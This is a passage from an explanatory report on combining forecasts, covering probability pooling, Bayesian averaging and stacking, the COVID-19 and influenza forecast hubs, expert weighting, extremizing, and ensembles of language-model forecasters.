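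Past observations may not show whether a weighted or unweighted average of climate models is better, even when the two project different futures. Grusdt and colleagues weighted 38 models by climate sensitivity, which noticeably lowered the warming projected for 2100. But the weighted average's error for 1950 to 2014 was only 0.4 percent lower than that of the unweighted average, because climate sensitivity has much less influence on warming so far than on warming later in the century.

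Scientists could fix the weights now, publish both weighted and unweighted projections, and compare both with observations as they arrive. Until there are enough observations, blind tests on new generations of models can at least identify methods that fail. For European rainfall, O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the methods may have failed because none directly constrained changes in large-scale atmospheric circulation, which strongly affects rainfall there. If a method that directly constrained these changes passed the same blind test, the case for weighting rainfall projections would be much stronger.

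## How should probability forecasts be combined, and what have epidemic forecasts shown?

Combining probability forecasts, unlike combining single numbers, requires deciding how uncertain the combined forecast should be. Averaging the models' probabilities gives a wider forecast than averaging their quantiles, which helps mainly when the models are overconfident. In epidemic forecasting, where dozens of teams submit forecasts every week, an equally weighted median has beaten most single models. Weighting models by their performance has often improved on that median, but not reliably.

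### Scoring a probability forecast

A probability forecast gives probabilities for the possible outcomes instead of a single predicted value. For a yes-or-no event such as rain, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probabilities they believe. If a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 70 percent, stating 70 percent gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while stating 100 percent gives 0.30, and lower scores are better. The absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome is not a proper score, because it would average 0.42 for the honest forecast and 0.30 for the exaggerated one.

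Calibration is how well stated probabilities match what happens. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time, and about 90 percent of outcomes fall inside the forecaster's 90 percent intervals. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is also calibrated but not very helpful, so sharpness matters too. Sharpness is how narrow a forecast is, regardless of the outcome. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, repeat the standard advice to make forecasts as sharp as possible without losing calibration. Overconfident forecasts are too narrow and underconfident ones too wide.

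Two proper scores for forecasts of quantities such as hospital admissions are the log score, described earlier for share returns, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will the outcome be at most x?".

### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

Howerton and colleagues use two bell-shaped forecasts as an example. One model's forecast of new cases has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the other's has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. There are three common ways to combine them:

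- The linear pool averages the probabilities. The first model gives a 50 percent chance of at most 100 cases and the second gives almost none, so the pool gives 25 percent.
- Quantile averaging averages the values at each probability. The models' 5th percentiles are 83.6 and 111.8, so the combined one is 97.7.
- The logarithmic pool multiplies the probability densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one.

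| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Chance of more than 125 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 110 | 12.7 | 87 to 127 | 8.2% |
| Quantile average | 110 | 7.5 | 98 to 122 | 2.3% |
| Logarithmic pool | 116 | 6.3 | 106 to 126 | 7.7% |

If a hospital had room for 125 cases, the linear pool of the two forecasts would give a risk of running out of room more than three times as high as their quantile average would.

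The linear pool is wider because its variance has two parts:

variance of the linear pool = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' means

Here these are 62.5 and 100, so most of the pool's uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models. The pool has two peaks, near 100 and 120. Quantile averaging gives a single bell curve halfway between them and leaves out the disagreement. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* proves that the two methods always give the same mean and that quantile averaging always gives the lower variance.

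Whether the extra width helps depends on how well calibrated the individual models are. Suppose A and B issue bell-shaped forecasts centred on their usual point forecasts. The average of the two centres has an MSE of 0.99, so a combined forecast should have a variance of about 0.99.

| Variances stated by A and B | Linear pool's average variance | Quantile average's variance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (1.00 and 1.21) | 1.22 | 1.10 |
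| One-fifth too low | 1.00 | 0.88 |

If A and B have the correct spread, both combinations are too wide, especially the linear pool. If A and B are overconfident by this amount, the linear pool's spread is almost exactly right, while the quantile average's variance is still about 11 percent too low.

People are often overconfident. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies of expert judgment and found that the quantile average would fail a calibration test at the 5 percent level in 28 of them. If the averages had been calibrated, typically only two or three would have failed.

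When there are no outcomes to check the forecasts against, Howerton and colleagues suggest choosing a combination method based on why the models disagree. If the models represent different ways the epidemic could develop, the combination should keep the disagreement, as the linear pool does. If they are noisy estimates of the same distribution, quantile averaging is more suitable.

The logarithmic pool gives more influence to sharper forecasts, which is why its mean in the example is 116. This is useful if the sharper model has better information, but harmful if it is overconfident. When the forecasts are bell curves, the pool's width doesn't depend on how far apart their centres are. If the second model's mean were 200 instead of 120, the standard deviation would still be 6.3. If one model gives an outcome zero probability, the pool does too, whatever the other models forecast.

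For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds, while the linear pool averages the probabilities. Forecasts of 10 percent and 1 percent combine to 3.2 percent in the logarithmic pool and 5.5 percent in the linear pool. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this example to argue for the linear pool. Forecasters can also push the linear pool's result towards 0 or 1 to correct for its underconfidence.

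### When are equal weights optimal?

Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, first released in December 2024, proves that the ambiguity decomposition also holds for the linear pool under a whole family of proper scores, called kernel scores. The family includes the squared error, the Brier score and the CRPS:

score of the pool = average score of the models − disagreement between them

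For example, if two models give rain chances of 90 and 50 percent and it rains, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The pooled forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09, and the improvement of 0.04 equals the variance of the two probabilities.

Krüger uses this to show that equal weights are optimal for a linear pool if two conditions hold:

- All the models have the same expected score.
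- Every pair of models has the same expected disagreement, as measured by the scoring rule.

The weights must also be fixed, non-negative and add up to one. Near copies in the pool break the second condition, but with only two models it always holds. The best weight on the first is then

w = ½ + (second model's expected score − first model's expected score)/(2 × their expected disagreement)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. For A and B under squared error, it gives 0.5 + 0.21/(2 × 0.45) = 0.73, the weight that Bates and Granger's formula gave.

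The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they concern true expected scores, so they don't involve estimation error. Krüger considers equal expected scores a plausible default when records are short or models' relative accuracy keeps changing. The result applies to linear pools, whereas epidemic hubs mostly combine quantiles. It also doesn't cover the log score or the quantile-based score that those hubs use.

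### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging is a linear pool whose weights are the probabilities that each model is the true one:

weight of a model ∝ its prior probability × the probability density it gave to the observed data

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". If a model has constants to estimate, the second factor averages over the values considered possible before the data arrived. Combining models this way is right if one of them is true and the prior probabilities are reasonable. If none is true, the weights still converge on a single model as data accumulate, much as AIC weights do.

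Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, illustrate this with observations from a bell curve with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models have the same standard deviation but whole-number means from 1 to 8, so all are wrong. The models with means 3 and 4 are the closest. If the n observations average exactly 3.4 and the prior probabilities are equal, the odds favouring the model with mean 3 over the one with mean 4 are e^(0.1n) to 1, or about 3 to 1 after 10 observations, 150 to 1 after 50 and 22,000 to 1 after 100.

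Yet the best mixture gives a weight of only about 0.6 to the model with mean 3 and 0.4 to the one with mean 4. It gives new observations about 7 percent more probability density, on geometric average, than the model with mean 3 alone. The weights can also become extreme before they are reliable. With 100 observations, the model with mean 4 gets more than 99 percent of the weight in about one sample in fourteen.

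Two other features make these weights hard to trust. Adding copies of a model raises its total weight. After 15 observations averaging 3.4, the odds are 4.5 to 1 for the model with mean 3 over the model with mean 4, but five copies of the second model would together outweigh the first. The weights also depend on how wide a prior the analyst chose for a model's constants. Yao and colleagues give an example in which making an already vague prior ten times wider hardly changes the fitted model but divides its posterior probability by about ten.

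### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights by how well the combination predicts, without asking which model is true. In the version that Yao and colleagues recommend, the analyst follows these steps:

1. Leave out one observation and fit every model to the rest.
2. Record the probability density each model gives to the omitted observation.
3. Repeat this for every observation.
4. Find the non-negative weights, adding up to one, that give the linear pool the highest average log score on the omitted observations.

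For forecasts over time, the analyst can use the models' past forecasts instead, because each was made before its outcome. With enough data, stacking approaches the best mixture. In the example above, it would keep both models, and adding extra copies of a model would not change the combined forecast.

Yao and colleagues also simulated outcomes that depended on 15 predictors and gave each of 15 models only one of them. Stacking had the best log scores, while Bayesian model averaging lost its advantage over picking one model as the sample grew. But stacking weights have to be estimated, and they were unstable in very small samples, so a forecaster with 20 quarters of data has much the same problem with them as with optimal weights for point forecasts.

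*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) considers a method in which a language model writes the candidate statistical models. The paper replaces the method's Bayesian weights with stacking because there is no reason to expect any of the candidates to be true.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The best evidence on combining probability forecasts in real time comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in April 2020. Each week, teams forecast reported deaths in each state for the next four weeks. Each death forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, from the 1st to the 99th percentile, and each case forecast consisted of seven. A 5th percentile of 40, for example, means a 5 percent chance of 40 deaths or fewer.

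The hub scored these forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), which approximates the CRPS. It starts from the width of each interval and adds a penalty if the outcome falls outside:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

Here α is the probability outside the interval. If a 50 percent interval runs from 40 to 60 and the outcome is 30, the score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. The WIS is a weighted average of these scores and the median forecast's absolute error, so both calibration and sharpness improve it.

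*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared the hub's equally weighted ensemble with 26 submitted models over 79 weeks to October 2021. The table gives the WIS relative to a baseline that repeats the latest week's deaths and whose uncertainty comes from past weekly changes. The scores adjust for differences in which weeks and places each team forecast.

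| Forecast of deaths | Relative WIS | Outcomes in 50% interval | Outcomes in 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| Best single model (UMass-MechBayes) | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| Second-best (Karlen-pypm) | 0.64 | 47% | 86% |
| Median of the 26 models | 0.89 | 40% | 78% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |

The ensemble beat the model that turned out best by only about 3 percent, and the typical model by about 31 percent. The second comparison matters more to a health agency, which couldn't have known in April 2020 which team to trust. The ensemble was the only forecast to rank in the top half more than 75 percent of the time, although it ranked first less often than any other model.

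Like most of the models in it, the ensemble did badly when trends changed. It tended to forecast too few deaths while they were rising and too many while they were falling. Its worst week for four-week forecasts was in early December 2020, when 15 of 26 models beat it.

Nearly all the models were overconfident. For 24 of the 26, fewer than 90 percent of outcomes fell inside their 95 percent intervals. A linear pool's wider intervals might therefore have helped, but a single absurd forecast can widen them enormously.

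### From the mean to the median

For its first seven weeks, the hub's ensemble took the mean of the models' values at each quantile. It switched to the median in late July 2020 because teams occasionally submitted absurd forecasts. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, attribute these to software errors, wrong assumptions or faulty data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a large batch of old deaths at once, and forecasts for the state then differed by orders of magnitude.

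In most weeks the mean and the median scored about the same, but the mean sometimes failed badly. Howerton and colleagues also note that an equally weighted median usually gives the same result whether it is taken across probabilities or quantiles.

A median of many models gives an outlying forecast almost no influence, which is a drawback when the outlier is right. In July 2021, for example, only one model in the hub forecast rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave. Screening out extreme forecasts has the same drawback.

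### Did performance weights help?

Ray and colleagues tested whether weights based on recent accuracy would improve the ensemble. Each week they took the ten models with the best relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and gave each a weight proportional to

exp(−θ × relative WIS)

The models get equal weights when θ is 0. When θ is 5, a model with a relative WIS of 0.6 gets 4.5 times the weight of one at 0.9. Each week, the researchers set θ to the value that would have given the ensemble the lowest WIS over the recent past.

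They fixed the method in May 2021 and then tested it on new forecasts until March 2022. The table compares the weighted median with the equally weighted median of all the models.

| Test | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| US, while developing the method | Better | Better |
| US, after fixing the method | Better | Worse |
| Europe, after fixing the method | Worse | Worse |

In forecasts of US deaths, the same few models kept performing well, and the weighted ensemble beat the equally weighted one in nearly every week. Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because deaths follow cases, so models can use case counts to predict turning points in deaths, whereas there is no equally good early signal for cases.

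In forecasts of cases, weights based on past accuracy changed too late. Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict the Delta wave, and it gained weight as a result. It then kept forecasting growth as the wave began to subside, and within a few weeks its score went from the best in the hub to the worst. Much the same happened with another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022. The weights that would have been best in one week were only weakly related to those that would have been best in the next.

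In Europe, about half the models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best overall left some countries with forecasts from very few models. Ray and colleagues suspect this partly explains the failure there, but they did not test a remedy.

The hub adopted the weighted median for deaths in November 2021. Two months later it capped each model's weight at 0.3. On past data, caps of 0.2 or 0.3 had greatly improved the weighted forecasts of cases, mostly near the peaks of waves, but a cap of 0.3 had made little difference for deaths. This evidence is weaker than the main test's, because the researchers chose the cap after seeing the outcomes.

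### Influenza since 2022

The CDC's influenza hub, FluSight, has a similar format, and its standard ensemble is also an equally weighted median. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested Ray and colleagues' weights, with the cap of 0.3, on forecasts of hospital admissions in three seasons (*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*). They used the past two, four or six weeks to set the weights and combined the models by weighted median or weighted mean. The table gives each version's WIS relative to that of the equally weighted median, so figures below 1 are improvements.

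| Weighted version | US 2022–23 | US 2023–24 | US 2024–25 | States 2022–23 | States 2023–24 | States 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
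| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

The weighted versions won 23 of the 36 comparisons, a better result for performance weights than in the COVID-19 case forecasts. No version won all six of its comparisons. The two-week mean came closest with five wins, but in the sixth its score was more than twice as bad as the equally weighted median's.

Past results were also a poor guide to which version to use. The six-week median was best for the whole US in 2023–24 but did 8 percent worse than equal weights the next season. For the states, the six-week mean went from the best version to the worst. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows may suit seasons with rapid changes, such as 2024–25, but three seasons are too few to test this. They still lean towards the equally weighted median until one weighted version proves consistently better.

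Teams change their models between seasons, so the weights have to be reset each autumn. The researchers had to wait at least six weeks before they could compare all the versions. In 2022–23 the epidemic came early, so part of the rise was over by then.

### Can a single model beat the ensemble?

An equally weighted ensemble isn't always the most accurate forecast. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that FluSight's ensemble ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23.

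The gain over individual models also varies by disease. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) assesses the UK Health Security Agency's equally weighted ensemble forecasts of hospital admissions. On average, the influenza ensemble's WIS per head of population was 58 percent better than the individual models', but the COVID-19 ensemble's was only 2 percent better. The agency added and dropped models during the winter, which makes these averages less reliable as a comparison.

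AI-written models are the strongest recent challenge to the COVID-19 ensemble. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite forecasting code repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. For each forecasting period of the 2024–25 season, the system chose a model using data from the previous six weeks. Its forecasts of US hospital admissions had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble.

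That is a 10 percent improvement, larger than the ensemble's lead over the best single model in 2020–21. But the researchers ran the test after the season, using data as of May 2025, while the hub's teams had only the figures available each week. Ray and colleagues warn that later revisions to the data can give a retrospective forecast a substantial advantage.

In a shorter test covering three weeks of forecasts, 14 of the system's strategies beat the ensemble. Ten of them were hybrids that merged ideas from existing models into new code. Such hybrids are another way to combine models, and a hub could include their forecasts in its median.

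## Do performance weights help when the forecasters are people or language models?

Performance weights have usually beaten equal weights for panels of experts, who differ in skill far more than most numerical models do. For language models, a simple average is again a strong default. Weights learned from hundreds of past questions have done better, but some of their advantage may come from correcting the models' biases rather than from giving more weight to the better models.

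### Cooke's classical model

Governments often need forecasts of quantities that data and models can't settle, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt, so they ask experts. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe Roger Cooke's method from the 1980s as the best-known way of weighting experts by performance, though a demanding one. It works as follows:

1. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity of interest. The expert does the same for about ten calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.
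2. The analyst calculates each expert's statistical accuracy, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
3. The analyst calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
4. Each expert's combined score is the product of the two.
5. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight, and the others get weights proportional to their combined scores. The analyst sets the cut-off that gives the weighted combination the best combined score on the calibration questions.
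6. The final forecast is a linear pool of the experts' probabilities with these weights.

Statistical accuracy falls very quickly as more answers fall outside an expert's ranges. The table is for ten questions, with half the answers below the expert's median.

| Answers outside the 90% range | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 0.000005 |

An expert who misses one answer gets 96 percent of the weight when combined with an expert who misses five, even if the second expert's information score is twice as high.

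*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies with panels of 4 to 21 experts. The best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's, which is roughly the difference between missing one answer in ten and missing eight in ten. In 12 of the studies, the weighted combination was the best expert's forecast alone, so the method is often closer to selecting one forecaster than to averaging several.

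### Testing the weights on new questions

In the same 33 studies, performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in all but one. But this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008 and tried a fairer test. He left out one calibration question at a time, set the weights from the others and forecast the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then applied this kind of test to more studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights with 28 studies, but not with 40.

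Cooke replied that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. For example, suppose two experts put the probability of a coin landing heads at 0.8 and 0.2, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Both experts did equally well, so weights based on the probability they gave these results are equal, and the combined forecast is 0.5. If the analyst leaves out a tail, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combination gives the missing tail a probability of 0.32. A missing head also gets 0.32, so the combination does worse than a forecast of 0.5 on every toss.

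The bias accounts for only part of the loss in this example. If the coin is fair, weights set from five heads and four tails would give the next result a probability of 0.32 half the time and 0.68 the other half. That is still worse on average than always forecasting 0.5, because the two experts are equally good and any difference in their weights is noise.

Later tests left out more questions at once. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible way of dividing the questions. Colson and Cooke set the weights from 80 percent of the questions, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later did the same in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020).

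| Test | Share of questions used to set weights | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | All but one | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke, 2008 | Half | 20 of 26 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | Every possible division | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | 80% | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2020 | 80% | 42 of 49 |

(The 49 studies in the last row extend Colson and Cooke's 33, and the 26 comparisons in the second row come from 13 panels.)

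If the two methods were equally good, 42 or more wins out of 49 would be extremely unlikely. But the size of the advantage depends on how much one values narrow ranges. In the 49 studies, performance weights had lower average statistical accuracy on the test questions than equal weights (0.43 against 0.54), and won because their ranges were narrower. With ten calibration questions, the 80 percent rule leaves only two for the test, which is too few to reveal much overconfidence, so the test may favour the narrower forecast. When Colson and Cooke set the weights from half the questions, performance weights won in 22 of the 33 studies, a smaller but still significant majority. The inventor of the method co-wrote both of the most recent tests.

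Performance weights improve point forecasts, but combining the experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their medians improves them more. Cooke and colleagues found that the simple average of the medians typically had an error 1.65 times as large as that of the performance-weighted distribution's median, and 1.46 times as large as that of the equally weighted distribution's median. The weights themselves therefore reduced the error by about 12 percent. Combining distributions made a large difference when 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their medians averaged 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to the true figure of 200.

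Evidence also suggests that the differences between experts are not just luck. Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers within each panel to create imaginary experts with no consistent skill. The best experts in the real panels stood out far more than chance could explain. Performance weights are therefore better justified here than in many pools of economic forecasts, where past rankings often fail to persist.

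### Small crowds and individual contributions

Averaging the judgments of a few people with the best records is a compromise between trusting one person and averaging everyone. Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed this "select crowd" in 2014. Across 90 existing datasets, they found that averaging the judgments of about five people, chosen by a sign of ability such as recent accuracy, worked well in a wide range of settings.

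A small crowd can do better than the full one if the people left out share a bias. Suppose 45 of 50 people forecast 1 unit too high on average, the other five are unbiased, and everyone also makes independent errors with a variance of 1. Leaving aside shocks that nobody could predict, the average of all 50 has an MSE of 0.83, compared with 0.20 for the average of the five unbiased people. Even if only three of the five people selected are unbiased, the MSE is 0.36. But if nobody is biased, cutting the crowd from 50 to five raises the MSE from 0.02 to 0.20.

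The Good Judgment Project selected forecasters on a large scale. It identified superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and Colson and Cooke note that it in effect gave 98 percent of its participants no weight. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. The median of about eight superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.111, compared with 0.145 for the median of about 49 members of the public. The superforecasters' score was 23 percent lower, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from skill and how much from effort.

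A person's past accuracy doesn't show whether they improve the group's forecast. In 2015, David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed weighting people by their contribution, which is how much worse the group's score would have been without them. Suppose four people give an event probabilities of 90, 60, 60 and 50 percent, and it happens. Their average is 65 percent, with a Brier score of 0.12. Without the first person, the score would be 0.19, so that person's contribution is +0.07. Without the last person, it would be 0.09, so their contribution is −0.03. The method averages each person's contributions over many questions, drops people whose average is negative and weights the rest in proportion to their averages.

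Budescu and Chen tested weighting people by how much each contributes to the crowd's accuracy. Among 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, this method beat both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy. A person who always agrees with the crowd has a contribution of zero, however accurate the crowd is, so the method accounts for duplicated information, which inverse-MSE weights ignore. But contributions measured on only a few questions are noisy, as estimated weights are.

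### When an average of probabilities is too cautious

Suppose two people each give an event a 50 percent chance. Each then learns a different fact that raises their estimate to 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. If the facts are independent given the outcome, someone who knew both would multiply the odds, getting 49 to 9, or 84 percent. Averaging the two forecasts gives 70 percent, which would be right if both people had learned the same fact.

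*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces this explanation and one other to a 2014 paper by Jonathan Baron and colleagues. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so when an event is nearly certain, random errors have much more room to lower a forecast than to raise it.

Pushing the combined probability towards 0 or 1 to correct for such caution is called extremizing. A common method uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

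log-odds of the combined forecast = d × average log-odds of the individual forecasts

With d = 1 this is the equally weighted logarithmic pool, and larger values move the combined forecast further from 50 percent. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden proposed d = √3, or about 1.73. For forecasts of 60, 70 and 80 percent, the log-odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39, which average 0.88. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.52, or a probability of 82 percent, compared with 71 percent when d = 1.

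This lowers the Brier score from 0.086 to 0.032 if the event happens and raises it from 0.50 to 0.67 if it doesn't. The push therefore helps only if such events happen more than about 76 percent of the time, halfway between the two forecasts.

Extremizing can make a forecast worse. If the people in the first example had all learned the same fact, 70 percent would already be right. The formula pushes forecasts away from 50 percent, so it turns a combined forecast of 45 percent into 41 percent, which is worse if the event happens. It also turns 5 percent into 0.6 percent, even if everyone forecasts 5 percent because that is how often such events occur. In that case the forecaster should push away from the usual frequency instead.

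Alur and colleagues tested extremizing on a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, in which a language model searches the news and makes ten separate forecasts of each event. Extremizing with a factor fixed in advance at √3 lowered the Brier score from 0.114 to about 0.108. When they learned the correction from a different set of questions, the score was 0.110. They think the forecasts needed extremizing mainly because the models' training makes them hedge towards 50 percent. Extremizing would also have improved the superforecasters' forecasts, with a best factor of 1.72, but they chose that factor using the same questions on which they measured the gain.

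### Averaging language models

In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues took the median of twelve language models' forecasts on 31 yes-or-no questions and found its accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. Douven's *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) calls this an important proof of concept. The models are now old, and 31 questions are too few to show that the two crowds are equally accurate.

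More recent work has tried to improve on simple averages. In Bridgewater's system, averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.118 for a single run to 0.114, and most of the gain came from the first five runs. Alur and colleagues also gave the ten forecasts to a language model and asked it for a better one.

| Way of combining ten runs | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model chooses the best forecast | 0.119 |
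| Model reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.117 |
| Simple average | 0.114 |
| Median | 0.114 |
| Model searches for evidence to settle disagreements | 0.113 |

The model did worse than the average when it had only the existing forecasts, partly because it gave too much weight to outlying opinions. It did slightly better when it could look for new evidence and changed the average only if it was highly confident. The first result is familiar from numerical models, where complex ways of combining the same information often do worse than equal weights.

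### How much do language models' errors overlap?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77 across the three pairs of models, with a range of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The models made their forecasts without searching for information, and all three are now several generations old.

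The paper describes the models as a single oracle with noise, but unpredictable outcomes are enough to make their errors correlated, as with numerical forecasts, because every forecast is compared with the same outcome. If an event has a 50 percent chance, the outcome contributes a shared variance of 0.25 to the errors. Suppose two models' forecasts vary randomly around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points, independently of each other and of the outcome. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't show that the models share the same flaws.

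With a correlation this high, averaging the three models would lower their Brier score by only about 15 percent, from 0.175 to about 0.149, which is still much worse than the human crowd's 0.084. Part of the remaining error comes from a shared bias, since all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

The gain from combining models also depends on which models are combined. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at a forecasting company, found that mixing GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points out of 100 over the better of the two. Adding an open model that they had trained for forecasting gained about 2.7 points, and the best mixture gave that model more than half the weight. Discussion between models also seems to depend on variety. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which exchanging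 views improved the accuracy of groups of different models, but not of groups of copies of one model.

### Learned weights for language models

The largest comparison favours unequal weights. Peng and colleagues took forecasts by 70 language models from ForecastBench and tested 1,121 pairs, leaving out the most accurate model in each of 16 groups. They learned the weights from about half of each group's questions and tested them on the rest.

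| Method | Matched or beat both members | Matched or beat the group's best model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights on probabilities | 96% | 28% |
| Learned weights on log-odds | 91% | 7% |
| Simple average | 66% | 6% |
| Average log-odds | 61% | 5% |

This agrees with the break-even rule for numerical models. With only two weights to estimate from at least 500 questions, estimation error would raise the Brier score by less than half a percent if the questions were independent. Using more than three models brought little further improvement.

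However, the learned weights didn't have to add up to one, so the comparison tests more than unequal weights against equal ones. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, two forecasts of 40 percent combine to 32 percent, which helps if both models' probabilities tend to be too high. Peng and colleagues ran a control experiment and concluded that correcting the individual models could not generally explain the gains. The main test also split related questions at random, so questions about the same events may have appeared in both halves, which would make the learned weights look better than they would on new events.

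Learned weights can also beat a simple average because the forecasts are so poor that it is best to mostly ignore them. Douven asked 15 language models, again without search, about 94 events that occurred after their training data ended. The simple average had a Brier score of 0.313, while weights learned by logistic regression from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. But always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25, so the regression was barely better than having no forecast. It was closer to the outcome than the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions, which suggests that it gained mainly by avoiding a few very large errors.

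These models were overconfident as a group, so extremizing would have made the combined forecast worse. For the ten larger models, averaging the log-odds, which usually gives more extreme forecasts than averaging probabilities, raised the Brier score from 0.312 to 0.360. The regression gave nine of the 15 models negative weights. The size of a model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy.

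Douven also shows that a language model's record can mislead anyone setting performance weights, because the model may remember a past event's outcome from its training data instead of forecasting it. On the original 208 questions, the average of the smaller models had a Brier score 36 percent higher than that of the larger ones. On the 94 later questions, the gap was only 9 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. A forecaster should therefore set weights only from questions that were still open when the model made its forecast, or whose outcomes the model could not have seen in training or found by searching.

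### Combining language models with people

A language model can improve a human forecast even if it is less accurate on its own. Alur and colleagues combined Bridgewater's system with prediction-market prices, which reflect the bets of many traders, and estimated the best weights for two sets of questions.

| Questions | System alone | Market alone | Weight on system | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
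| 322 heavily traded markets, five dates each | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.106 |
| 76 market questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 | 0.079 |

On the heavily traded markets, the combination's Brier score was about 4 percent lower than the market's, although the system alone was less accurate than the market. On the smaller set, the system was much more accurate than the market, and adding market prices made its forecasts slightly worse. The 95 percent interval for the system's estimated weight there was wide, from 0.42 to 1.00.

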